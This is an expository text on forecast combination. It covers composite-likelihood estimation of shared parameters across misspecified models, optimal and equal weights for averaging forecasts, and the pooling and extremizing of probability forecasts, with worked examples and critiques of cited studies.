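Cutting feedback only works if the forecaster trusts one part of the model, and often they trust none of it. An economist may have several models of the same economy, each missing something important, and need to estimate a parameter they share, such as how strongly people dislike risk. Canova and Matthes (2021), in *Dealing with misspecification in structural macroeconometric models*, propose estimating that parameter from all the models at once, in the hope that the models' errors partly offset each other.

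### The composite likelihood

Suppose there are two models. Both contain the shared parameter θ, and each also has parameters of its own, η₁ or η₂. The forecaster raises each model's likelihood to a power between 0 and 1 and multiplies the results. The powers are weights that add up to 1. In logarithms, this *composite likelihood* is

log CL = ω log L₁(θ, η₁) + (1 − ω) log L₂(θ, η₂).

The estimates are the values that maximize this sum. Since θ appears in both terms, its estimate is a compromise between the models. Each model's own parameters appear in only one term, so once θ is fixed, they depend only on that model's data. The models can use different variables, records of different lengths, or a mixture of quarterly and annual data.

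This is complete pooling for θ and no pooling for everything else. The weight ω affects the common value of θ, but the two models still cannot have slightly different values.

Canova and Matthes argue that estimating a shared parameter from several wrong models together should help, because an estimate from one wrong model shifts to make up for that model's worst flaw. The estimate can shift less if it also has to fit a model with different flaws.

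### One risk-aversion parameter in two equations

Their main example concerns the risk-aversion coefficient γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people as they consume more. A standard model of saving implies

growth of log consumption = A + ρ log(1 + R) + noise,

where R is the interest rate and ρ = 1/γ. If γ is high, people dislike uneven consumption, so a higher interest rate does little to make them postpone spending. A model of labour supply contains the same parameter:

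log consumption = B + ρ log(output) − δ log(hours worked) + noise.

The forecaster estimates ρ jointly and keeps A, B, δ and the two noise variances separate. If V₁ and V₂ are the variances of the two separate estimates of ρ, the joint estimate is approximately their weighted average, with a weight on the saving equation of

x = (ω/V₁)/[ω/V₁ + (1 − ω)/V₂].

For example, suppose the saving equation alone gives ρ = 0.4 with a variance of 0.04, and the labour equation gives ρ = 1 with a variance of 0.01. A value near 1 would agree with *A New Method of Estimating Risk Aversion* (Chetty, 2006), which uses evidence on labour supply to estimate an average γ of about 1. With ω = 0.5, x is 0.2 and the joint estimate is 0.88. With ten times as much labour data, x would fall to about 0.02 and the joint estimate would rise to 0.99.

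The formula contains the variances of the two estimates but not their biases, so a wrong model with plenty of data can dominate the result, just as a large biased source dominates a pooled average. A forecaster who suspects this has to allow for it through ω.

### When the biases cancel

If the separate estimates have biases B₁ and B₂, the joint estimate has a bias of

xB₁ + (1 − x)B₂.

If B₁ is positive and x = 0.5, the joint bias (B₁ + B₂)/2 is smaller in size than B₁ when B₂ lies between −3B₁ and B₁. For other weights, the lower limit is −B₁(1 + x)/(1 − x) and the upper limit is still B₁.

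The table shows the joint bias when B₁ = 0.2 and x = 0.5.

| Bias of second estimate | Joint bias | Joint bias is smaller than that of |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | −0.3 | the second only |
| −0.3 | −0.05 | both |
| −0.1 | 0.05 | both |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | the first only |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | the second only |

An average of two estimates is never further from the truth than the worse one, so joint estimation protects against relying on the worst model. The average is less biased than the better estimate only if the two errors have opposite signs and, with equal weights, the larger error is less than three times the size of the smaller. If both models err in the same direction, the joint bias falls between their individual biases. Having models with different flaws therefore matters more than having many models, and economists trained in the same tradition may well leave out the same things.

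Averaging can also reduce random error, especially if the models use separate data. If B₁ and B₂ stand for the whole error of each estimate, including chance, and E for an average over many samples, the joint estimate has a lower mean squared error than the first one alone when

E(B₂²) < [(1 + x)/(1 − x)] E(B₁²) − [2x/(1 − x)] E(B₁B₂).

Canova and Matthes print (1 − x)/(1 + x) and x/(1 + x) in place of these two fractions, but those expressions do not follow from their starting inequality. Their version for uncorrelated errors is correct.

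### A simulated test

To test the method, Canova and Matthes simulated series in which each value depends on the previous value, a new shock and the previous shock:

zₜ = azₜ₋₁ + eₜ + beₜ₋₁.

They then fitted two wrong models. The autoregressive (AR) model leaves out the previous shock, and the moving-average (MA) model leaves out the previous value. The shared parameter was σ, the standard deviation of the shocks. They tried equal weights, weights based on each model's error in a training sample, and weights estimated along with everything else.

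The table gives the mean squared error of the estimate of σ in six of their fifteen settings, all with a true σ of 1.

| a | b | Periods | Composite, estimated weights | Composite, equal weights | AR alone | MA alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 50 | 0.006 | 0.009 | 0.027 | 0.009 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 250 | 0.003 | 0.012 | 0.032 | 0.004 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.008 | 0.011 | 0.012 | 0.030 |
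| 0.6 | 0.8 | 50 | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.035 | 0.060 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 50 | 0.008 | 0.077 | 0.008 | 0.368 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 250 | 0.002 | 0.136 | 0.002 | 0.414 |

The composite with estimated weights had a lower error than both single models in twelve of the fifteen settings, tied with the better model in two and did worse than it in one. Equal weights did much worse when one model was nearly right and the other badly wrong. With a = 0.9, b = 0.2 and 250 periods, they gave an error of 0.136, compared with 0.002 for the AR model alone.

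This failure occurs because, apart from the influence of the priors, the composite estimate of σ² is the weighted average of the two models' separate estimates. With a long record, the estimate of σ² is about 1.03 under the AR model and about 2.8 under the MA model. Their average is 1.9, which makes σ about 1.39 and the squared error 0.15, close to the figure in the table.

The successes are harder to explain. Each model treats some of the series' predictable movement as shocks, so both tend to overestimate σ, and averaging two overestimates cannot cancel the bias. Canova and Matthes point out this upward bias when they introduce the simulation, although elsewhere they describe the biases as negatively correlated. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.8, the estimated weight on the AR model was 0.99, so the composite estimate should have been almost the same as the AR model's, yet its error was 0.009 and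 the AR model's was 0.035. Opposite biases do not explain this difference, which may come from chance errors in short records or details of the Bayesian computation.

The results for other shock sizes also have a problem: the AR model's reported error falls from 0.176 to 0.007 as the variance of the shocks rises from 0.2 to 1.2. Multiplying every shock by a constant should only rescale the series, so the error should rise in proportion to that variance. The simulation is therefore better evidence of the danger of equal weights than of a general advantage for composite estimates.

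Canova and Matthes also compared the models by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures distance from the data's true distribution and is used to define pseudo-true values. They conclude that for each type of process, some version of the composite was closer to the truth than either single model. In their figures, this holds in only nine of the fifteen settings. The single MA model was closest in the other six, which include all five settings with a shock variance of 0.5 or less.

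### What estimated weights measure

Estimating the weights avoided the worst failure because the bad model received almost no weight. For given parameter values, log CL is linear in ω, so it is highest when all the weight is on the model with the higher likelihood. The prior on ω and uncertainty about the other parameters keep the weight away from 0 and 1 in short records. When the models explain the same data, the weight on the better one approaches 1 as the record grows, much as in Bayesian model averaging. The forecaster then in effect chooses one model and gains little from joint estimation.

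If the models explain different data, the weights are harder to interpret. Canova and Matthes note that a model with several badly specified equations can receive a low weight even if the equations containing the shared parameter are correct. The weights can also depend on the units of measurement. Expressing a series in percentage points instead of fractions lowers its log-likelihood by about 4.6 per observation, although the model's fit is unchanged. If only one of the models uses that series, that model's estimated weight falls.

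### How much of a temporary income gain people spend

Canova and Matthes applied the method to American data from 1980 to 2017, asking how much of a temporary rise in income people spend. In the simplest model, the share spent at once is

r/(1 − ρ + r),

where r is the interest rate and ρ now stands for the persistence of temporary income changes. At a quarterly interest rate of 1%, people spend about 2 cents of each extra dollar if ρ is 0.57 and about 7 cents if it is 0.87, because a longer-lasting gain is worth more.

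They estimated a common ρ in five models. The table gives the median estimates with 68% intervals.

| Model | Persistence of temporary income |
|---|---|
| Basic | 0.57 (0.44–0.66) |
| Precautionary saving | 0.91 (0.90–0.91) |
| Business cycle with production | 0.52 (0.41–0.63) |
| Some households spend all their income | 0.56 (0.46–0.65) |
| Some households cannot borrow freely | 0.77 (0.70–0.84) |
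| Composite | 0.87 (0.80–0.95) |

The median of the five estimates is 0.57, but the composite is close to the estimate from the precautionary model, in which people save more when their income is uncertain. That model had by far the narrowest interval and received the highest weight. Because all five models use the same series, the composite interval includes a correction to avoid counting the same evidence several times.

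Using the composite ρ generally raised the estimated share that people spend and brought the models closer together. This agreement is weak evidence of accuracy because the models had to use the same value for the parameter that mattered most. A better check is what people did with actual tax rebates. Canova and Matthes cite a study in which American households spent 20–40% of their 2001 rebate in the first quarter and about 60% within two quarters. The composite ρ generally moved the estimates toward these figures, but four of the five models still implied that people spend less than 30% over two years.

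The composite also described the income data less well than the best single model. Its divergence was 0.009, compared with 0.0041 for the precautionary model and more than 0.03 for each of the other four. Canova and Matthes still recommend the composite to anyone who worries that a different model may fit better in future. That is a reasonable precaution, but they did not test it by forecasting data left out of the estimation.

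### Technology shocks: information or contamination?

In their second application, Canova and Matthes asked how much of the fluctuation in American output comes from changes in technology. They began with a well-known model that includes investment, wages and many other features, and fitted it to seven data series from after 1984. They then paired it with a much smaller model that has no capital and uses three of those series. The only parameters the two models shared were the persistence of temporary technology shocks and the slope of the Phillips curve, which measures how strongly inflation responds to firms' costs.

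| | Large model alone | Estimated with small model |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence of technology shocks | 0.14 | 0.93 |
| Slope of the Phillips curve | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Price stickiness | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Persistence of shocks to consumer preferences | 0.76 | 0.23 |

The estimates of price stickiness and the persistence of preference shocks also changed, even though the models did not share these parameters, because the large model had to fit its data given the new values of the shared ones. When estimated alone, the large model attributed 30–40% of output fluctuations to technology at horizons of two to eight years. With the joint estimates, technology became the main cause at all horizons beyond a year.

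Canova and Matthes regard the small model's influence as informative. In the large model, technology affects many equations, so errors in any of them can distort the estimated persistence of technology shocks. In the small model, technology enters only the equation for how households spread their spending over time. The small model also received a weight of 0.63, which they take as a sign that it is less misspecified.

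But the small model could equally be biasing the large one. It has no capital, so it cannot explain lasting movements in output by investment and may attribute them to lasting technology shocks instead. Imposing its estimate on a model that does include investment would then carry the error over. The weight of 0.63 is little help in deciding between these possibilities, because the two models explain different sets of series.

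The fit does not settle the question either. For output and inflation, the divergence was 0.025 for the composite and 0.021 for the large model alone. Canova and Matthes conclude that very different parameter values fit the data about equally well, and that economists should not dismiss technology shocks. Their results support both conclusions but do not show that the composite estimate is better. They also show that the usual margins of error reveal little about misspecification. The large model's estimate of persistence had a standard error of 0.004, and adding a second model moved the estimate by almost 200 times that amount.

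The benefit is clearer when the first model provides no information about a parameter. In *A composite likelihood approach for dynamic structural models*, Canova and Matthes describe a model in which firms set prices partly by expected future inflation. If every shock lasts only one period, expected future inflation is always at its normal level, so no amount of data can show how much weight firms give it. Adding a second model, in which changes in costs last longer, can make it possible to estimate that weight. But the joint estimate then depends entirely on the second model, and the first can't offset its bias. Canova and Matthes warn that if the two models describe price-setting differently, the added bias may outweigh the added information.

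### One name, two meanings

However, a parameter with the same name may not be the same quantity in every model. Jacob and colleagues point out that a parameter gets its meaning from the model it belongs to, so treating two parameters as equal because they share a symbol is an additional assumption that needs justification.

In the risk-aversion example, the γ in the saving equation describes how willing people are to move spending from one year to another. It describes their attitudes to risk only under a particular, convenient assumption about preferences. If people who dislike gambling are willing to postpone spending, the two equations may be estimating different quantities, in which case a combined estimate would describe neither.

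The slope of the Phillips curve raises the same difficulty. Canova and Matthes estimated it in five models and obtained medians from 0.05 to 0.62. The 90% intervals for two models ended at 0.07, while another model's began at 0.44. The composite estimate was 0.26, and its interval of 0.18 to 0.40 excludes three of the five medians. The composite alone does not show how much the models disagree.

Canova and Matthes reply that researchers can let such a parameter differ across models. If the models share no parameters, the method gives each model's separate estimates. In the study of temporary income, for example, persistence in the business-cycle model comes largely from productivity, whereas the other four models take income as given. Canova and Matthes therefore repeated the estimation without the business-cycle model, and the composite estimate fell only from 0.87 to 0.85.

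This answers the objection in principle, but the researcher still has to decide which parameters mean the same thing in different models, and the composite likelihood does not test that decision. Repeating the analysis with a parameter shared and then unshared at least shows how much the results depend on that choice. The researcher can also pool the parameter only partially, although two or three models provide very little evidence about how far apart its true values are likely to be.

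## Averaging finished forecasts: weights, shared errors and selection

Averaging finished forecasts requires less than estimating a shared parameter, because the forecasts only have to be about the same quantity. The models behind them may have nothing else in common, and some of the forecasters can be people.

### One joint model or an average

Csurilla and Csató (2026), in *Match forecasts in UEFA club competitions*, used both approaches to predict football matches in the Champions League and the Europa League. They used two measures of each club's strength before the season: its Elo rating, which depends on past results, and the market value of its squad, as estimated by users of the website Transfermarkt. Their joint model was one regression on both measures. For the average, they fitted a separate regression on each measure and gave the two forecasts equal weights. They also tried weights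 estimated from forecasts for earlier seasons.

The table shows the errors for 600 matches from 2023 to 2025. The first column gives the typical error in goals. The second gives 100 times the ranked probability score, which measures the error in the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss.

| Method | Goal difference | Win, draw or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Elo rating only | 1.710 | 19.73 |
| Market value only | 1.710 | 19.53 |
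| Joint model | 1.698 | 19.54 |
| Average, equal weights | 1.695 | 19.43 |
| Average, estimated weights | 1.686 | 19.48 |

The plain average did at least as well as the joint model, although the differences are too small to rule out chance. For goal difference, the average is equivalent to a regression on both measures with restricted coefficients. In separate regressions on all five seasons of data, a rise of one standard deviation in a club's advantage over its opponent added 0.98 goals when measured by Elo rating and 0.94 when measured by market value. Averaging the two regressions halves these coefficients to 0.49 and 0.47. The joint regression gave 0.66 and 0.36, which fit the past matches better. But the two measures have a correlation of 0.88, so the data contain little information about their separate effects, and the joint regression did not predict new matches better.

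### The best weights for two forecasts

Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, using the past errors of each set to choose the weights. Suppose that both forecasts are unbiased and that their errors have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ. With weight w on the first forecast and 1 − w on the second, the error variance of the combination is

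w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂,

which is smallest at

w* = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂)/(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂).

Suppose the standard deviations are 1 and 2 and the correlation is 0.8. The best weights are 2.4/1.8 = 1.33 on the first forecast and −0.33 on the second. The next table compares these weights with three simpler choices and shows what happens if the correlation turns out to be 0.5.

| Weights | Error variance, ρ = 0.8 | Error variance, ρ = 0.5 |
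|---|---|---|
| 1.33 and −0.33 | 0.80 | 1.33 |
| 1 and 0 (better forecast alone) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 (best if ρ were 0) | 1.31 | 1.12 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 2.05 | 1.75 |

The second forecast gets a negative weight because the two forecasts tend to err in the same direction and the second usually errs by more. If the first forecast is 100 and the second is 103, both are probably too high, so the combination is 99, below both. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues show in *The forecast combination puzzle* that one weight becomes negative when the correlation between the errors exceeds the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger, which is 0.5 here.

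The negative weight helps only if the estimated correlation is close to the true one. If the true correlation is 0.5, the weights of 1.33 and −0.33 do worse than the better forecast alone. The number of quantities to estimate also grows quickly with more forecasters, as ten forecasters have ten error variances and 45 correlations.

### Shared errors limit the gain

Now suppose that n forecasts are equally good, each with an error variance of 1, and that every pair of errors has correlation r. The variance of their plain average is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

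[n + n(n − 1)r]/n² = r + (1 − r)/n.

Adding forecasters reduces only the second term. With r = 0.5, ten forecasters are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones, because the average of their forecasts has a variance of 0.55, compared with 0.5 for the average of two independent forecasts. The table gives the equivalent number of independent forecasters for other cases.

| Forecasters | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
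|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Unlimited | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

This helps to explain why early studies disagreed about how many forecasters to consult. Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, describes one study that recommended between 6 and 20 forecasters, with more if they differed more, and another in which the first two or three provided most of the improvement.

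Forecasters' errors are normally highly correlated, partly because they all miss the same surprises. Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, tried to separate these surprises from the forecasters' own mistakes. They used predictions of American output from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll that began in 1968. Even after they removed an estimate of the unpredictable part, the errors were positively correlated for every pair of forecasters with at least 40 quarters in common, and strongly correlated for most pairs. However, they made that estimate with a simple autoregression, so the measured correlations are too high if the forecasters all knew something it left out.

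Averaging can't remove a bias that all the forecasters share, whatever the weights, because the weights add up to 1. The football forecasts shared a bias towards underestimating the home team's chances. In the 172 matches where the equal-weight average gave the home team a 20–40% chance of winning, the mean forecast was 31%, but home teams won 38% of the time. Home wins were also more common than predicted in every other range.

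Adding an intercept to the combination can correct a shared bias if the bias is stable. When Csurilla and Csató estimated weights for goal difference, the intercept was about a quarter of a goal in the home team's favour. This combination reduced the typical error from 1.52 to 1.49 goals in 2023/24, but the overall figures imply no improvement in 2024/25.

The squared error of an average forecast is never larger than the mean squared error of the individual forecasts, and it is smaller whenever they disagree. It can still be much larger than the squared error of the best forecast. The average's squared error equals the mean squared error of the individual forecasts minus their variance around the average. If two forecasts are 98 and 106 and the outcome is 100, their squared errors are 4 and 36, with a mean of 20. Each forecast is 4 away from their average of 102, so their variance is 16,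 and the squared error of the average is 20 − 16 = 4.

### The forecast combination puzzle

If forecasters knew the best weights, using them could never be worse than using equal ones. In practice they have to estimate the weights, and equal weights often do better, a pattern economists call the *forecast combination puzzle*. Clemen's review, which lists more than 200 works, concludes that simple combinations often do well compared with complex ones. For example, in one forecasting competition with 1,001 economic series, a plain average was more accurate than the other combination tested. The pattern has not held in every study. *The Combination of Forecasts* (Winkler and Makridakis, 1983) tested five ways of estimating weights, and two of them did better than the plain average.

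Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the puzzle to chance errors in weights estimated from short records, which equal weights avoid. Their simulations also support the common advice to ignore correlations when estimating weights, as in the third row of the table for two forecasts. These weights vary less from sample to sample, although they are not the best possible.

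Claeskens and colleagues worked out the cost of these errors. If the estimated weight w is independent of the two forecasts, it adds

(variance of w) × (variance of the difference between the forecasts)

to the error variance. In the example with ρ = 0.8, the difference between the forecasts has a variance of 1.8. If the estimated weight has a standard deviation of one third, the extra variance is 0.2, which cancels the whole advantage of the best weights over the better forecast alone. A weight estimated from the same data as the forecasts can also be correlated with them. The combination is then biased even if both forecasts are unbiased.

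Elliott and Liao point out that estimation error can explain the puzzle only if better weights would bring little gain. Under favourable conditions, estimating weights for m forecasters by regression on T past outcomes raises the error variance by about (m − 1)/T times its value at the best weights. In the same example, this increase is 0.8/T, while the best weights reduce the variance by 1.25 compared with equal weights, so even a very short record would justify estimating the weights.

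The result changes if the forecasters are similarly accurate. Suppose the second standard deviation is 1.1 instead of 2. The best weights are then 0.73 and 0.27, which give a variance of 0.968, compared with 0.993 for equal weights. The best weights therefore reduce the variance by only 0.025, while having to estimate them adds 0.968/T, so estimated weights need about 40 past outcomes to match equal weights. For a quarterly forecast, that is ten years. With ten forecasters instead of two, estimation would add about nine times as much variance.

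Professional forecasters resemble the second case, since those in the survey who predicted the same quarters had similar error variances. Elliott and Liao formed 6,648 groups of three forecasters with more than 40 quarters in common, and equal weights did better than estimated ones on new data in about half of the groups. Equal weights are optimal whenever each forecaster's error variance and its error covariances with the others add up to the same total, even if some pairs are more closely correlated than others.

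The best weights may also change over time. A regression then estimates their average over the past, which may not suit the next forecast. In *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths in the United States* (2023), Ray, Brooks and colleagues compared combinations that ignored teams' past accuracy with ones that gave more weight to teams with better records. The teams' relative accuracy was unstable, and some teams' forecasts were occasionally far from the reported data. The researchers concluded that an equally weighted median of all the forecasts was a good choice for public health officials, but that weights based on past accuracy could help where some teams had stable records of good performance.

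If a change lasts long enough, weights can adapt to it. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata*, combined three forecasts of British inflation. One used only past inflation, another used economic indicators, and the third used tens of thousands of individual shop prices a month. Their method kept shifting weight towards whichever forecast had recently done best. Before 2020, the combination was about as accurate as the past-inflation forecast. When inflation became volatile after 2020, the weight on the shop-price forecast rose, and the combination was more accurate than the past-inflation forecast at every horizon from 1 to 24 months.

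### When learned weights win

If estimation error explains the puzzle, learned weights should win when there are many past outcomes and the forecasters differ greatly in quality. *Which Model, For Which Variable?* (Fracarolli and Riezler, 2026) provides such a case. It combines 14 models, with separate weights for each variable, to forecast up to 94 measurements and treatments, such as heart rate and drug doses, for intensive-care patients over the next 24 hours. The data come from five hospital databases, which range in size from about 4,500 stays to about 77,000.

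On average across the databases, weighting all 14 models equally gave a mean squared error 4.8% lower than the best single model's, and learned weights gave one 8.7% lower. Fracarolli and Riezler then added a much stronger model, a set of gradient-boosted decision trees, along with two traditional statistical methods. With these included, equal weights did slightly worse than the best single model in four of the five databases, by 0.04% to 2.3%, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Learned weights still did better than the best model in all five, by 2.9% to 5.9%, and the improvement was significant in four. This second comparison is weaker evidence than the first because Fracarolli and Riezler made it after seeing results on the test data.

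The learned weights could not be negative and had to add up to 1. For variables with few observations, the method also pulled the weights towards a simple rule based on the models' ranking. Unrestricted regression weights improved on the best single model by only 4.9% on average in the first comparison, and did worse than it in one database. Even with this much data, some variables had too few observations to support 14 unrestricted weights.

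### Choosing whom to average

Equal weights do badly when a few good forecasters share a pool with many poor ones. A possible remedy is to exclude some forecasts and average the rest.

The simplest methods use only the current forecasts. A *trimmed mean* drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest forecasts, while a *Winsorized mean* replaces them with the nearest remaining ones. If five forecasts are 1, 2, 2, 3 and 12, their plain average is 4. Trimming one forecast at each end gives 2.33, and Winsorizing gives 2.4. Both methods protect against typing errors and wild guesses, but they also discard an extreme forecast from someone who knows something the others do not.

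In *The Wisdom of Select Crowds* (2014), Mannes, Soll and Larrick proposed ranking forecasters by a sign of ability, such as the accuracy of their recent forecasts, and taking a plain average of the top few forecasters' predictions, typically five. In simulations and 90 existing datasets, these averages were accurate under a wide range of conditions. Relying on the whole crowd or on the single best forecaster worked well in some settings and badly in others.

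The intensive-care forecasts support averaging a small group of models. Using the single model with the best record for each variable reduced the error by 3.8% compared with the best single model overall. A plain average of the five best models for each variable reduced it by 7.0%, while averaging the same five models for every variable reduced it by only 4.9%. Weighting the five models chosen for each variable in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5 increased the reduction only from 7.0% to 7.2%, so choosing the right models mattered more than weighting them.

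However, individual accuracy is not always enough to identify the best group. Suppose two forecasters have independent errors, each with a variance of 1. Eight others copy the average of those two forecasts, and each adds an error with a variance of 0.5, of which 0.4 is shared because they all read the same misleading report. All ten forecasters have an error variance of 1, so their records look equally good. But the average of the first two has an error variance of 0.5, while the average of all ten has an error variance of about 0.76. The best weights are one half on each of the first two forecasters and zero on the rest.

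This example follows a pattern that Elliott and Liao derived for equally accurate forecasters whose errors are never negatively correlated, with negative weights ruled out. In the cases where equal weights do worst compared with the best combination, that combination drops some forecasters and takes a plain average of the others.

Diebold and Shin had reached a similar answer from data in *Machine Learning for Regularized Survey Forecast Combination* (2019). Their method chooses weights by minimising the sum of past squared errors plus two penalties:

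λ₁ Σ|wᵢ| + λ₂ Σ|wᵢ − 1/s|,

where s is the number of forecasters with a weight other than zero. The first penalty pushes some weights to exactly zero, and the second pulls the remaining ones towards equality. When Diebold and Shin applied the method to the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters and set the penalties with hindsight, the best solution discarded most forecasters and averaged the rest. They then designed simpler rules that search directly for a good group to average. These did better than the plain average and the median of all the forecasts, and about as well as the forecaster who turned out to be the best.

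### Combining past records with current forecasts

Su, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, use both kinds of information. The simplest version of their method chooses weights that minimise

Σwᵢ²(xᵢ − x̄)² + λ Σ(wᵢ − sᵢ)²,

where xᵢ is forecaster i's current forecast, x̄ is the plain average and sᵢ is a weight based on past errors. The weights must add up to 1 and cannot be negative. The first term reduces the weight of forecasts far from the average, and the second pulls each weight towards the one that the forecaster's record suggests. A larger λ gives more influence to the records, and Su and colleagues choose it by testing several values on recent forecasts.

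Suppose three forecasters with equally good records predict 2, 3 and 7. With λ = 10, their weights are 0.33, 0.42 and 0.24, and the combined forecast is 3.65, compared with a plain average of 4.

Su and colleagues tested an average of six versions of this method against other combinations. They used Walmart sales forecasts from the top 15 teams in a 2020 competition, and forecasts from the American survey for 2000 to mid-2025. The table shows how each method's error differs from the plain average's, so negative figures are improvements. The survey figures are averages of the results for the current quarter and the next.

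| Method | Walmart sales | Output growth | Change in unemployment | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | +0.2% | −0.1% | −0.9% | −0.2% |
| Winsorized mean | +0.6% | −0.2% | −0.9% | −0.3% |
| Plain average of forecasters who improved past averages | −0.9% | +1.1% | +48% | +5.0% |
| Weights from past errors, one correlation for all pairs | −2.3% | +0.5% | +0.4% | +2.2% |
| Regression weights, unrestricted | +166% | +72% | +67% | +43% |
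| Regularized ensemble | −4.5% | −4.1% | −5.7% | −2.5% |

The unrestricted regression shows how large estimation error can be. In the Walmart test, it estimated weights for 15 teams from 21 days of forecasts. With 20 teams, its error was more than six times that of the plain average.

Past records were more useful for the Walmart forecasts than for the survey. The same teams forecast sales every day, whereas members of the survey panel join and leave, so many have short or incomplete records. The regularized ensemble did better than the plain average in both settings. Its advantage was statistically significant at the 5% level for sales, unemployment and inflation, but not for output growth.

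Neither test is conclusive. The Walmart test covered only one week. In the survey, the extreme movements of 2020 probably influence the results for output and unemployment heavily, because the error measure squares each miss.

Small groups also seem to do better in the Walmart data, where the plain average of the top five teams had an error about 5% lower than that of the top 50. But Su and colleagues took the teams from the competition's final ranking, which covered the week they used for testing, so a forecaster choosing teams in advance would not have had it.

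## Combining probabilities from people, models and AI systems

Suppose two forecasters both start by giving an event a 50% chance, then each looks at some evidence and reports 80%. If they looked at the same evidence, the combined forecast should also be 80%, because the second report adds nothing. If their evidence was independent, the combined forecast should be about 94%. Going from 50% to 80% raises the odds from 1:1 to 4:1, so each forecaster's evidence must be four times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't. When the evidence is independent, these two factors of four multiply, giving odds of 16:1.

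The reports are identical in both cases, so they can't show which answer is right. Changing the weights doesn't help, since any weights that add up to 1 turn two reports of 80% into 80%.

### Two ways to average probabilities

The *linear pool* averages the probabilities, with equal or unequal weights. The *log-odds pool* converts each probability p to log[p/(1 − p)], averages the results and converts the average back to a probability. The table compares equally weighted pools with the correct probability when the forecasters started at 50% and had independent evidence.

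| Reports | Linear pool | Log-odds pool | Right answer if evidence is independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 80% | 80% | 80% | 94% |
| 60% and 90% | 75% | 79% | 93% |
| 50% and 99% | 74.5% | 91% | 99% |
| 20% and 80% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The log-odds pool gives more influence to forecasts near 0% or 100%, where a small change in probability is a large change in the odds. This helps if a forecaster who reports 99% knows something the others do not, but hurts if that forecaster is overconfident. A single report of 0% makes the pooled forecast 0%, even if everyone else reports 60%.

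### Why an average of calibrated forecasts is underconfident

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Ranjan and Gneiting proved in *Combining Probability Forecasts* (2010) that a linear pool of calibrated forecasts is not calibrated if the forecasts ever differ. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) extends the proof beyond yes-or-no events.

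Let Y equal 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A calibrated forecast X has an expected squared error of E(Y²) − E(X²), where E stands for an average over many events. Let P be the linear pool and D the average squared distance of the individual forecasts from it. The pool's expected squared error is then

E(Y²) − E(P²) − 2D.

One D comes from the rule in the previous section that disagreement lowers the error of an average. The other comes from the individual forecasts being more spread out than the pool. A calibrated pool would have an error of E(Y²) − E(P²), so the pool can be calibrated only if D is zero, meaning the forecasters never disagree.

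The same algebra shows that the pool is underconfident. For each percentage point that it moves away from the event's long-run frequency, the true chance of the event moves by an average of

1 + D/Var(P)

points, which is more than one.

For example, suppose an event happens half the time, and two forecasters each get an independent clue that is right 80% of the time. Each reports 80% or 20%. They agree 68% of the time, and when both report 80%, the event happens 94% of the time. The pool's forecast of 80% is then 30 points above the long-run frequency, while the true chance is 44 points above it. Here D is 0.0288 and Var(P) is 0.0612, so the formula gives a ratio of 1.47, which matches 44 divided by 30.

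The pool still predicts better than either forecaster alone, with a mean squared error of 0.131 compared with 0.16. But adjusting the pool's 80% forecasts to 94% and its 20% forecasts to 6% would reduce the error further, to 0.118.

### Extremizing

The usual correction is *extremizing*, which pushes the pooled forecast away from 50%. A simple version multiplies the average log-odds by a factor *a* greater than 1. If two forecasters both report 80%, *a* = 2 gives 94%, which is correct if their evidence is independent, while *a* = 1 leaves the forecast at 80%. If they see the same clue half the time and independent clues otherwise, without knowing which, the correct forecast is 86%, which requires an *a* of about 1.3.

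Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) give two reasons for extremizing in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*. First, each forecaster gives a less extreme probability because they lack the others' evidence, as in the example above. Second, random errors near the ends of the scale pull a linear pool towards the middle. Suppose the right odds are 9 to 1, or 90%. One forecaster reports odds three times too high, which is 96%, and another reports odds three times too low, which is 75%. The linear pool is 86%, although the errors in the odds are equal and opposite. The log-odds pool gives 90%, so it doesn't need extremizing to correct this kind of error, but it still does when forecasters have separate evidence.

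The best-known evidence comes from a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by the American intelligence agencies. In *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model* (2014), Satopää, Baron and colleagues used forecasts of 69 events by more than 1,300 people. Their rule averages the log-odds of the forecasts, then makes that average more extreme by a single estimated amount. It was more accurate than several standard ways of combining the forecasts.

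That result doesn't justify extremizing every pool. Forecasters who read the same news need little extremizing, as the opening example shows, and overconfident forecasters may need none. If the clues in the earlier example were right only 65% of the time but the forecasters reported 80%, two independent reports would imply a true chance of 78%. The plain average of 80% would be about right, and extremizing to 94% would be far too high.

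Extremizing, which pushes the average forecast away from 50%, can move it in the wrong direction because the natural starting point is the event's base rate, which may be far from 50%. Suppose two forecasters know that such events happen 90% of the time, and each lowers the forecast to 80% after seeing independent evidence against this one. Combining their evidence gives 64%, but extremizing would raise the forecast above 80%.

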